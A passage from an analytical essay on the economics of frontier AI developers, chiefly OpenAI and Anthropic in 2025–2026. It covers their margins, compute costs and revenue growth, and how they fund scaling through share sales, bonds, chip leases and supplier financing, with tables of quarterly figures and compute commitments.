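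The margin depends heavily on whether it includes the cost of serving free users. OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, but only about $4.5 billion of that served paying customers, according to a report in The Information that the researchers cite. Counting only that $4.5 billion against revenue of $13.1 billion would give a margin of about two-thirds. The remaining inference spending, around $4 billion, went to people who didn't pay. The free service can be seen as selling below cost or as a form of advertising. It may also start to cover some of its own cost, since OpenAI has begun to show advertisements to some ChatGPT users and its projections imply between $2 billion and $15 billion a year from them.

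OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which became public after the study, avoid this problem. They show $19.2 billion of research and development spending, over a quarter more than the researchers estimated. If the same share of that spending fell between April and August, GPT-5's development cost was closer to $7 billion than $5 billion, and *r* was about 0.3.

The accounts also show that OpenAI would have had an operating loss of $1.7 billion without any research spending, because it took in $13.1 billion and spent $14.8 billion on everything except research. Research therefore accounts for 92% of its $20.9 billion operating loss. These figures are the same whether the accountants treated free users as a cost of sales or as marketing.

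That is enough to reject Altman's claim that OpenAI would have been "very profitable" without training, at least for 2025. Some of the $14.8 billion was pay in shares, and excluding it might turn the small loss into a small profit. But Zitron calculates in Where's Your Ed At that OpenAI would have lost $2.2 billion in 2024 even if training had cost nothing.

### Are AI companies already profitable?

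Some optimists argue that AI companies already make money on each answer they sell, and that this is the profit that matters. They point to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Independent companies sell access to these models for far less than the leading developers charge for theirs, and they have little reason to do so at a loss. The leading developers' models may cost more to run, but the optimists doubt that the extra cost uses up the whole difference in price. They conclude that if funding vanished, developers would keep running their existing models and make money from them.

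Optimists accept that a model soon becomes outdated, but they see this as a problem for one company rather than for the industry. They argue that a model becomes outdated because someone releases a better one. If nobody can afford to do that, existing models keep their customers for years, and their profits eventually pay for modest improvements.

Zitron objected that when Altman called inference profitable, he was leaving out "training, staff, R&D, sales and marketing, and any other indirect costs". If a developer has to keep releasing new models to hold on to its customers, the cost of developing them is as permanent as the cost of running them, and investors can't learn much from a profit that excludes it.

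By June 2026, Anthropic's margins had already contradicted his prediction that inference would stay expensive, and the models the company released that September are further evidence against it. They cut customers' costs for typical work by 25% to 40% compared with the models they replaced. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic said it had done this through lower prices and greater efficiency, without giving up its margins.

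His point about development is stronger. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, made the same point to Amodei, saying that a developer that stopped training would make a profit for two months and then lose its margin because it would no longer have the best model. Anthropic's prospectus supports this, acknowledging that the company must release increasingly capable models to attract customers and increase revenue, according to The Indian Express. Many businesses already use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and move work between them after each release, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

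Amodei answered that the cost of training would level off, if only because compute was growing about threefold a year and the economy could not grow that fast. Developers would then spend about the same on each new model and improve it through better methods. He expected three or four developers to survive and earn moderate profits, as cloud providers do, because few newcomers could raise the money and find the expertise to compete. Patel objected that this would require developers to keep finding better methods forever, since one that stopped improving could charge no more than the best alternative was worth. Amodei thought the high cost of entry and the differences between models would protect margins anyway.

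The two sides mostly describe different events. Zitron and Patel are right that a developer's profit won't last if it stops training while its rivals continue. But if money runs short for every developer at once, the optimists are probably right that existing models would stay in use and earn money. In either case, AI would not keep advancing at its current pace.

In Amodei's example, suppose investors withdraw at the start of 2025. The company can then spend only the $2 billion of revenue from its last model on the next one, instead of $10 billion, and it has no loss that year. If each model still returns twice its cost, the company can spend $4 billion in 2026, $8 billion in 2027 and $16 billion in 2028. Its spending on a new model passes $10 billion three years later than it would have with investors' money. Progress from larger training budgets is therefore much slower, even though every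 model is profitable.

### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's accounts give a better test than OpenAI's because they cover a period when the loss from selling models nearly disappeared. In 2024 Anthropic spent $1.94 on compute for each dollar of revenue, a gross margin of −94%, according to figures from The Information cited by the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz. The margin was slightly positive in the first half of 2025 and about 85% a year later.

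Over the same year, Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, as The Indian Express reports. Tom's Hardware has estimated how that spending divides between customers and research, which gives these shares of revenue:

| Compute as % of revenue | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 88 | 15 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 10 | 4 |
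| Training, research and internal use, at least | 103 | 36 |
| All compute | 201 | 55 |

About half of the fall came from a lower cost of serving customers per dollar of sales. Most of the rest came from research compute, which grew more slowly than revenue. Anthropic still increased its spending on compute for training, research and its own work from about $1.2 billion to $5.9 billion.

These shares are less certain than the totals. Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool and doesn't explain how it divides their cost between research and customers. A different method could make inference look cheaper or more expensive. For example, moving $1 billion from research to the cost of serving customers would lower the gross margin by about six percentage points.

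However, Anthropic was not selling below its compute cost in 2026, whichever method is used to divide its costs. All its compute cost 55 cents per dollar of revenue, so 45 cents would have been left even if every chip had been serving paying customers. In the first half of 2025, compute cost twice as much as the company's revenue, so outsiders could reach a conclusion only by trusting how the company divided that cost between serving customers and building new models.

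Smaller developers show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compiled figures from the documents that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they sold shares in January 2026. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $38 million on inference and $142 million on research compute. Z.ai had revenue of $27 million in half a year and spent $9 million on inference and $183 million on research compute. Both companies earned more than they spent on inference but lost money because of what they spent on developing new models.

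The rule about *r* and *g* explains why Anthropic came so close to breaking even. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue, or about $10.7 billion, after paying for service, marketing and the fees of partners who resell Claude. Its figures imply that Anthropic spent about $2.2 billion on research and administration in the first half of 2025. The $10.7 billion could have covered nearly five times that amount. Anthropic spent slightly more than five times as much, which left it with an operating loss of $693 million.

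So for one year Anthropic financed almost all of a very rapid expansion from its own sales. This is much better than Amodei's example, in which outsiders pay for 80% of each new model. But it took a 14-fold increase in revenue, which few companies have managed and which Anthropic would find hard to repeat from a much larger base.

### When a profit means too few chips

Amodei offered another interpretation of a profit like the one Anthropic made in the spring of 2026. A developer has to order compute a year or two before it knows how many customers it will have. In his view, a profit means that the developer underestimated demand, and a loss means that it overestimated it. In his illustration on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. If fewer customers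 come than expected, the developer has more chips for research but may lose money. If more come, it has fewer chips for research and its profit rises.

Anthropic's results fit this description fairly well. The company links its improved margins to compute it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and says customers consistently wanted more than it could supply. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic made its first operating profit.

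In the third quarter, Anthropic bought more capacity at short notice. It spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which costs more than capacity ordered in advance, and its revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.72, Sacra reports. Total compute spending rose from about 48% of revenue to 58%, and the company returned to an operating loss. Competition also pushed prices down, and Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

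Compute costs can therefore be a low share of revenue because models are efficient or because chips are scarce, and both were probably true for Anthropic. Some of its second-quarter profit may have come from chips that its researchers would otherwise have used.

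## Is revenue growing fast enough to pay for further scaling?

Anthropic's sales covered almost all of its costs in the first half of 2026, because its revenue had risen 14-fold in a year. Few companies grow that fast two years in a row. If revenue growth slows while spending keeps climbing, AI companies have to cover the difference with outside money. Anthropic's revenue roughly kept pace with its spending in the first nine months of 2026, but OpenAI's fell behind, and OpenAI's plan for catching up requires sales to triple in 2027.

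### Revenue by quarter

| | Anthropic, $ billion | Growth on previous quarter | OpenAI, $ billion | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 2.0 | 47% | — | — |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 4.7 | 132% | 5.7 | — |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 11.6 | 144% | 6.7 | 18% |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | 17.0 | 47% | 10 | about 50% |

Anthropic's 2026 figures come from its amended prospectus, as reported by Sacra. Its figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the full-year total minus the first nine months. OpenAI's figures come from investor documents and unnamed sources. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) gives OpenAI's second-quarter revenue, and Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering* gives the 18% growth rate.

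Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell by two-thirds in a single quarter, to 47%, which unsettled investors just before the company sold shares. Its growth had slowed to the same rate in 2025, when revenue roughly doubled in the second quarter, then grew 76% in the third and 47% in the fourth. After that, growth rose sharply again.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) connects Anthropic's take-off with coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision. These became much more useful around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. ChatGPT had a similar effect on OpenAI, whose revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. On this reading, Anthropic's slowdown is the end of a spurt and a return to growth of 47% a quarter, which is still fast enough to multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year.

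Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Without them, Anthropic's revenue would have been $600 million higher and would have grown by about 52%. thezvi blames a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO* adds that Meta and Microsoft, both large customers, were using their own AI tools more.

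Some customers probably moved to OpenAI, whose growth sped up in the same quarter. Combining the two companies' revenue removes the effect of such moves, although it mixes two accounting methods. The total grew by 75% in the second quarter and 48% in the third, so switching can't account for the whole slowdown. Growth of 48% a quarter is still about as fast as in 2025, when the combined run rate more than quadrupled, according to You and Bye.

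Anthropic's revenue growth may have slowed further during the summer. Sacra estimates that its run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, only 23% in about three months. The 47% figure would lag behind such a slowdown because a quarterly total partly reflects growth in the quarter before. Business Standard reports that, according to someone who attended an investor presentation, Anthropic expected to reach $110 billion by the end of the year. That would require growth of almost 40% in two months.

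### OpenAI's $70 billion run rate

In late September 2026, news reports put OpenAI's run rate close to $70 billion. In October, documents that OpenAI had shared with its backers put it at almost $50 billion. Only the lower figure fits third-quarter revenue of $10 billion.

A $50 billion run rate means that OpenAI took in about $4.2 billion in September. That leaves $5.8 billion of third-quarter revenue for July and August, or $2.9 billion a month, compared with $2.2 billion a month in the second quarter. That growth is steep but possible. A $70 billion run rate would mean $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion for the other two months. OpenAI's monthly revenue would have had to dip below its second-quarter level and then nearly triple in September.

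Reports differ on where the higher figure came from. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that it was mainly meant to be comparable with Anthropic's figure, which includes the full price of sales through cloud companies. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* cites a similar account, in which the figure was $68 billion and counted gross revenue from partnerships. However, according to Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?*, investors calculated the figure themselves by adding 70% growth to an estimate of $40 billion for August, which also gives $68 billion.

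An older estimate supports the accounting explanation. Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* put OpenAI's February run rate at $25 billion, or about $35 billion with the full value of Microsoft's sales through its Azure cloud. The larger figure is about 1.4 times the smaller, the same ratio as $70 billion to $50 billion.

OpenAI's own revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in September. Including the share kept by cloud companies such as Microsoft, customers may have been paying about $70 billion a year for its models. The larger figure is a better measure of demand, but the smaller one matters for funding because OpenAI can't spend the cloud companies' share on training models.

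The same adjustment makes much less difference to Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source who said that leaving out the cloud companies' cut would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%. Reuters' analysis implies a reduction of about 8%, since the partners take about 16% of what they sell and handled about half of Anthropic's sales in 2025. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would then be between $15 billion and $16 billion, still more than 50% higher than OpenAI's.

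Even $50 billion may slightly overstate OpenAI's annualized revenue. At September's rate, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion without any growth, and Tom's Hardware France reports that OpenAI expects only $13 billion. Either OpenAI is forecasting cautiously or September was an unusually good month.

### What OpenAI's forecasts require

Dina reports OpenAI's forecasts of revenue and cash burn, which also imply how much the company plans to spend. If OpenAI collects its revenue in cash the same year it records it, spending equals revenue plus cash burn.

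| $ billion | 2025 | 2026, forecast | 2027, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13 | 35 | 105 |
| Cash burn | 8 | 45 | 40 |
| Implied spending | 21 | 80 | 145 |
| Share of spending covered by revenue | 62% | 44% | 72% |

The 2025 column depends on the $8 billion figure, which probably measures cash. If it does, OpenAI's revenue grew 2.7-fold in 2026 but its spending almost quadrupled, so revenue covered a smaller share of spending than in 2025. The improvement forecast for 2027 depends both on revenue tripling and on spending growth slowing sharply, to 81%.

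Revenue and cash receipts aren't quite the same. When a customer pays for a year in advance, OpenAI receives all the cash at once but records the revenue month by month. When a business pays after using the models, OpenAI records the revenue before the cash arrives. If advance payments are growing, OpenAI is spending more cash than the table implies.

Starting from $13 billion in the last quarter of 2026, OpenAI would have to grow by about 30% in every quarter of 2027 to reach $105 billion. It grew by 18% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 50% in the third, and its own forecast implies 30% for the fourth. Slower growth has a large effect on the burn:

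| Growth per quarter in 2027 | Revenue, $ billion | Share of $145 billion covered | Cash burn, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 105 | 72% | 40 |
| 18% | 80 | 55% | 65 |
| 12% | 70 | 48% | 75 |

Even if OpenAI doubled its revenue to $70 billion, it would burn nearly twice as much cash as it forecasts. The last column assumes that spending doesn't change. If OpenAI saved 40 cents of computing costs for each dollar by which revenue fell short of its forecast, it would burn about $61 billion at $70 billion of revenue.

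OpenAI's record suggests that spending is harder to forecast than sales. Tom's Hardware France reports that the $35 billion of revenue for 2026 is 16% above an earlier estimate, and that OpenAI originally expected to burn $25 billion. The original plan was therefore about $30 billion of revenue and $55 billion of spending. Revenue was $5 billion higher than planned, but spending was $25 billion higher, partly because hardware became more expensive. If spending exceeded the plan by the same proportion in 2027, OpenAI would burn about $65 billion more, whereas missing the revenue forecast by a third would add $35 billion. But OpenAI has more control over its spending than over its sales, though signed compute contracts limit that control.

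Anthropic needs growth too. It has commitments of $69.8 billion due in the 12 months from October 2026, according to Sacra. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* says nearly all of its commitments are for compute and infrastructure. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in $68 billion over those months, slightly less than it has to pay. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, it would need about $120 billion, which would take growth of around 24% a quarter. Its run rate grew at about that pace between July and October. New contracts would raise the revenue it needs.

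### Will customers keep spending more?

Most of Anthropic's growth has come from existing customers. Its net revenue retention is about 900%, which The Indian Express explains to mean that customers who spent $100 a year ago now spend $900, after allowing for those who cut back or left. Anthropic's total revenue grew about 13-fold over 12 months, so customers from a year earlier account for very roughly 70% of it. Retention at that level can't last, because another year of it would take those customers' spending from $35 billion to more than $300 billion.

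Anthropic has become less dependent on a few buyers. In 2025, two customers supplied a quarter of its revenue. Its five largest accounts supplied 36% in the first quarter of 2026 and 21% in the third. Quarterly revenue from the top five roughly doubled over that period to $3.6 billion, while revenue from everyone else more than quadrupled to $13.4 billion. If Anthropic lost Meta or Microsoft, it could probably make up the lost sales within a few months, provided revenue from its other customers kept growing as fast as it has.

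Anthropic's customers have committed to little future spending, however. Usage charges bring in 79% of its revenue, and they fall as soon as a customer uses Claude less. Sacra reports that Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver at the end of September, less than one quarter's revenue and only a fifth of the payments it owed over the following year.

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its sales in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Business Standard attributes this share to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers, though The Indian Express describes a broader set of violations. Blocking these customers would reduce revenue but could slow competitors who copy Claude.

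More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in a year, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Anthropic therefore has fewer large companies left to sign up, but $100,000 is a tiny sum for a business of that size, and most could spend far more if the models proved worth it.

Customer counts and retention rates measure what businesses pay for AI, but not whether they earn more as a result. Some buyers report large savings, but many of the reports come from interested parties. For example, Sacra cites the accounting and consulting firm PwC, which says it cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. PwC also sells Claude to its consulting clients. If customers are still experimenting and find that the savings don't justify the bill, they can reduce their usage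 much faster than Anthropic can reduce its compute commitments.

OpenAI gets a larger share of its revenue from consumers than Anthropic does, but most of them use ChatGPT for free. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Advertising could bring in money from the rest, but in August it was on course for only $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*. The same article cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that businesses now supply most of the company's revenue. To triple its sales, OpenAI will probably have to win many more of the business customers that Anthropic depends on.

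### Falling prices and open models

Competition for those customers is pushing prices down. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September 2026, and OpenAI cut the price of one of its leading models by a factor of five in July, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The article also cites an estimate by the investment research company Morningstar that the price of processing a given amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents.

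A developer would need an estimated 34 times as much usage to keep its revenue constant if its customers kept buying an old level of performance, but customers tend to move on to newer models. Anthropic still charges $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5 and $50 per million for Fable 5.1. Its revenue grew 12-fold in the year to the third quarter despite the price cuts.

Analysts disagree about whether usage will keep growing fast enough to offset falling prices. Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar told TechCentral.ie that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending if usage kept growing at its current rate. Jung In Yun of Fibonacci Asset Management said in Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* that prices could fall further and strong usage might not bring equally strong revenue. It's doubtful that usage would keep growing at the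 rate Khan describes. Usage would have to rise by 25% to offset a 20% price cut, but to ten times its original level to offset a 90% cut.

Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices, partly because a company that sells access to another developer's model has no training costs to recover. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by TechCentral.ie. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, costs half as much as Opus 5.5.

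On Vercel, a platform through which software developers send requests to many models, open models handled 13% of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic nevertheless received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers seem to use cheap models for routine work in bulk and pay much more for a smaller amount of difficult work. Vercel's users can switch models unusually easily, so large companies may be slower to change.

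Anthropic says that more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. If open models are only four months behind, a developer can charge a high price for each new model only briefly. This supports Zitron and Patel's argument that development is a permanent cost. It also means that a developer is likely to lose revenue quickly if a shortage of money delays its next model while competitors keep releasing theirs.

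### Can progress pay for itself?

New models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute, which helps produce better models. The strength of this feedback loop (You and Bye) depends on where the revenue growth comes from. Some comes from diffusion, as more people start using existing models. That would continue for a while if models stopped improving, but eventually the market would fill up. The rest comes from progress, as better models do work that earlier ones could not. If every advance opens a new market, as chatbots and then coding agents did, revenue can keep growing as long as models keep improving.

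The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed a model that relates AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research, as You and Bye note. Revenue is a plausible guide to capability because customers pay for work they can use, whereas an AI model can score well on a test and still be of little use in an office. It is imperfect because revenue also rises when more customers adopt existing models and falls when competitors cut prices.

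Revenue from coding is tied especially closely to research because developers' own researchers use the same coding agents that customers pay for. A model that brings in more revenue from programmers may therefore also speed up work on its successor. According to Financial Express, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. People still have to choose what to build and experiments still need chips, so that figure doesn't mean research went ten times faster. But if AI reduces the cost of developing a better model, a given amount of revenue buys more progress.

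The ratio *r* of a model's earnings to its development cost gives a rough measure of how far the loop can pay for itself. Suppose *r* is 0.6 and investors give a developer $10 billion for a model. The model earns $6 billion, which pays for more development, which earns $3.6 billion, and so on. The original $10 billion eventually supports

10 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $25 billion

of development. At an *r* of 0.4, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, the total is about $17 billion. Once *r* reaches 1, the loop can keep going without outside money.

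This assumes that *r* stays the same, which it may not. Anthropic's third quarter showed that revenue depends on how a model compares with its rivals as well as on how capable it is, so developers can all improve their models without all earning more. You and Bye also calculate that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years. They don't consider that a reasonable forecast, so either growth slows or AI transforms the economy first.

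The loop also makes a developer more sensitive to how much investors provide. At an *r* of 0.6, each dollar they withhold eventually reduces development spending by $2.50, because the developer also loses the revenue that the unbuilt models would have earned.

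## Will investors and lenders keep covering the gap?

In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking investors for money. Anthropic raised $107 billion, while OpenAI wanted about a fifth as much and was still trying to fill its round in early December. Developers can also borrow, lease chips instead of buying them, or take money from the companies that sell them computing capacity. Each source has its own conditions, and different events would cut each one off.

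### Selling shares

A company that sells new shares gives up part of its ownership but never has to repay the money, which suits a developer that expects years of losses. In a private sale, it negotiates with a limited group of investors who can't easily resell their shares, so most count on a later stock market listing or takeover to get their money back. If they doubt the shares will sell for more later, they hold back or demand a lower price now.

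OpenAI faced that doubt in the autumn. In March it had raised $122 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). That round valued the company at $852 billion. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (TechCentral.ie, 2026). Investors paid in the first $11 billion on 6 November. They included the Japanese investment company SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund (Xataka, 2026).

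TechCentral.ie writes that some investors disliked the way OpenAI presented its lower valuation as a benefit to them, and that critics distrusted its annualised revenue figures. Advisers also described an unprecedented lack of interest among wealthy private clients. But the $1.25 trillion valuation is still 47% higher than the one investors accepted in March, so many of those who declined may have objected to the price rather than the company.

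OpenAI could probably raise $20 billion by selling shares at a lower price. It would have to sell 1.6% of the company at a $1.25 trillion valuation, or 3.2% at half that valuation. A low price is a bigger problem when the sums are large. OpenAI expects to burn roughly $190 billion from 2028 to 2030, and raising that much would require selling about 15% of the company at $1.25 trillion, or 30% at half that valuation.

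A public listing reaches far more buyers, but its success depends on the state of the market that week. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares on the Nasdaq at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, the most in any listing to date, and raised another $26 billion in a private placement (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears*, 2026). On the first day of trading, 19 November, worries about AI pushed the main US stock indexes to seven-month lows, but Anthropic's shares still closed 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

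The gain disappeared within a week. The shares closed at $81.90 the following Tuesday, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. Anthropic keeps the $107 billion even if its share price falls. But people who bought at the first-day peak of $111.50 had lost more than a quarter of their money by that Tuesday, and they may be warier of the next AI listing.

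That listing will probably be OpenAI's. The company has postponed its planned listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027, which leaves it dependent on private investors for longer. Altman said in September that he was delaying because of concerns about AI safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). Dina reports that two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improves quickly.

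### Are investors leaving AI or choosing between developers?

Judging by the amounts raised, investors don't seem to be withdrawing from AI. In 2026, OpenAI announced rounds that brought in or promised $133 billion. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) and $107 billion in November. Together, the two companies raised or were promised at least $305 billion that year, including $118 billion in November, when the market was falling.

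Investors had good reason to prefer Anthropic. In the third quarter it had 70% more revenue than OpenAI and a far smaller operating loss. Anthropic listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI's target was only 17% lower. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that the two valuations shouldn't be within 20% of each other. Xataka writes that another investor called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing.

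But investors also lowered what they would pay for AI companies in general. In late October, Tully put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, but the company settled for at least $300 billion less. The same scepticism hurt the shares of Nvidia, Meta and Google. Investors were most likely choosing between developers while becoming more cautious about all of them.

The comparison is also a little unfair to OpenAI. It had raised $122 billion eight months earlier, so its keenest backers may already have owned as much of it as they wanted. Many funds and ordinary savers who can buy listed shares also can't join a private round.

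If investors just move money from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI may have to shrink its plans, but Anthropic can buy the chips OpenAI gives up. Total spending on frontier AI then falls only if Anthropic spends less of the money or spends it later. A shortage of money would slow the whole field only if investors put less into all the developers combined, which they hadn't done by early December.

### Why lenders are harder to persuade

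A shareholder in a successful developer may make ten times the original investment, but a lender gets back only the loan and the interest. Lenders therefore care more about whether a company could fail to repay them than about how much it might earn. Credit rating agencies grade that risk. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or "junk".

Anthropic's credit rating determines how much it can borrow. Investors hold about $8.6 trillion of investment-grade corporate bonds and only about $1.7 trillion of US junk bonds, NDTV Profit reports. Many pension funds and insurers have rules against buying junk bonds. Anthropic has $447.5 billion of commitments due by the end of 2030, about a quarter of the size of the US junk bond market, so it couldn't realistically fund most of them with junk bonds.

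Several large bond-fund managers expect Anthropic to get a rating in the double-B range, one or two notches below investment grade. The smaller agency KBRA had already rated it BB+, one notch below, in June. CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating*, a second-hand account, says KBRA used a risk-scoring system because it had too little data for a full financial model. The three largest agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had not yet published ratings when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

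Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, described Anthropic as having "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations" in The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). He thought its current debt level would justify an investment-grade rating, but that rating agencies would also weigh its future payments, short history and financial ties to its suppliers. Anthropic has a $15 billion credit line from a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley.

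Even a good credit rating doesn't guarantee eager lenders. SpaceX won investment-grade ratings from all three large agencies soon after its listing and sold $25 billion of bonds in June. The bonds immediately fell in price, which The Business Times says stunned lenders. OpenAI has no rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing more expensive for it.

### Leasing chips with borrowed money

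Anthropic has arranged to use lenders' money without issuing bonds itself. In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to lend $63 billion to a new single-purpose company. The company will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, which makes Google-designed AI chips called TPUs. It will lease this equipment to Anthropic from 2027 and use the rent to repay its lenders (Khaleej Times, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, 2026).

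Senior lenders provide about $43.5 billion of the loans and get paid first. Junior lenders get paid after them and charge more for the risk. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom has promised to cover the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

Suppose the company still owes $60 billion when Anthropic defaults, and the used equipment sells for $20 billion. Broadcom guarantees the lenders' recovery up to 72.5% of the debt, or $43.5 billion, so it pays the remaining $23.5 billion. The lenders recover that guaranteed amount, which is enough to repay the senior layer, and lose the other $16.5 billion. If the equipment sells for more than $43.5 billion, Broadcom pays nothing.

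Interest rates show how much lenders value this promise. In an earlier $35 billion deal, lenders charged 5.75% on the debt that Broadcom guaranteed and 8.5% on the debt that depended on Anthropic alone, CoinGape reports. Junior lenders in the October deal are getting more than 10%, according to CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO*. The deals differ, but the higher rate suggests lenders became more cautious about Anthropic over the summer, even as its revenue grew.

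This kind of financing can continue only while a financially strong company guarantees it. Broadcom's guarantees could cost it up to $29 billion on the first deal and about $43 billion on the second. Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that its risk would rise if it did several such deals in quick succession. A fall in chip prices would also scare lenders, because the chips are their collateral. Andrew Giudici of KBRA told Fortune that TPUs would be harder than Nvidia's chips to lease to someone else, since fewer companies use them.

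### When suppliers pay their own customers

Suppliers also invest directly in developers. AMD, a chipmaker, has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with computing capacity worth more than $20 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If Anthropic spends AMD's investment on that capacity, the money returns to AMD as sales, and Anthropic has in effect paid for some of its chips with shares.

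Broadcom's arrangement with its customer Anthropic is more direct. Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom through convertible notes to cover lease payments on its equipment. Google offers another $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). Together, the three could lend Anthropic up to $77 billion.

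Critics call this circular financing and worry that it makes demand look stronger than it is, because a supplier that funds its customers can report sales that those customers couldn't otherwise afford. They also worry that if Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose a large customer, have to pay out on its guarantees, and hold loans that might never be repaid, all while used chips flooded the market. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, said that supplier guarantees can make each loan safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

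Sellers of expensive equipment often have reason to help buyers pay for it. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs these deals to compete with Nvidia, which supports financing for some of its large buyers. A chipmaker can also judge better than most banks what a used chip is worth and who else might want it.

The danger of circular financing depends on how much money comes from outside the circle. Anthropic's customers paid $33 billion for its services in the first nine months of 2026, and most of that came from businesses that don't sell it chips. The $77 billion of supplier loans is optional and is less than a tenth of what Anthropic has committed to spend. Circular financing therefore explains only a small part of Anthropic's demand for compute. But the guarantees make Broadcom's finances depend on Anthropic's, so a fall in Anthropic's revenue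 would hurt Broadcom too.

Suppliers may also stop funding Anthropic for reasons unrelated to its finances. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell models that compete with Claude. Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that the three companies increasingly saw it as a competitor and had been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). Anthropic says money from its listing could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and funding sources.

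### How much has Anthropic promised to spend?

Press reports of Anthropic's compute commitments range from $441 billion to more than $900 billion. The totals come from different versions of its prospectus, and some include spending that Anthropic could cancel.

The September draft is the easiest to take apart, because Reuters gives the terms for each supplier:

| Supplier | $ billion | Can Anthropic get out? |
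|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | 161.2 | No, except after a default |
| Google | 111.1 | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | 110.0 | No, it must pay any shortfall |
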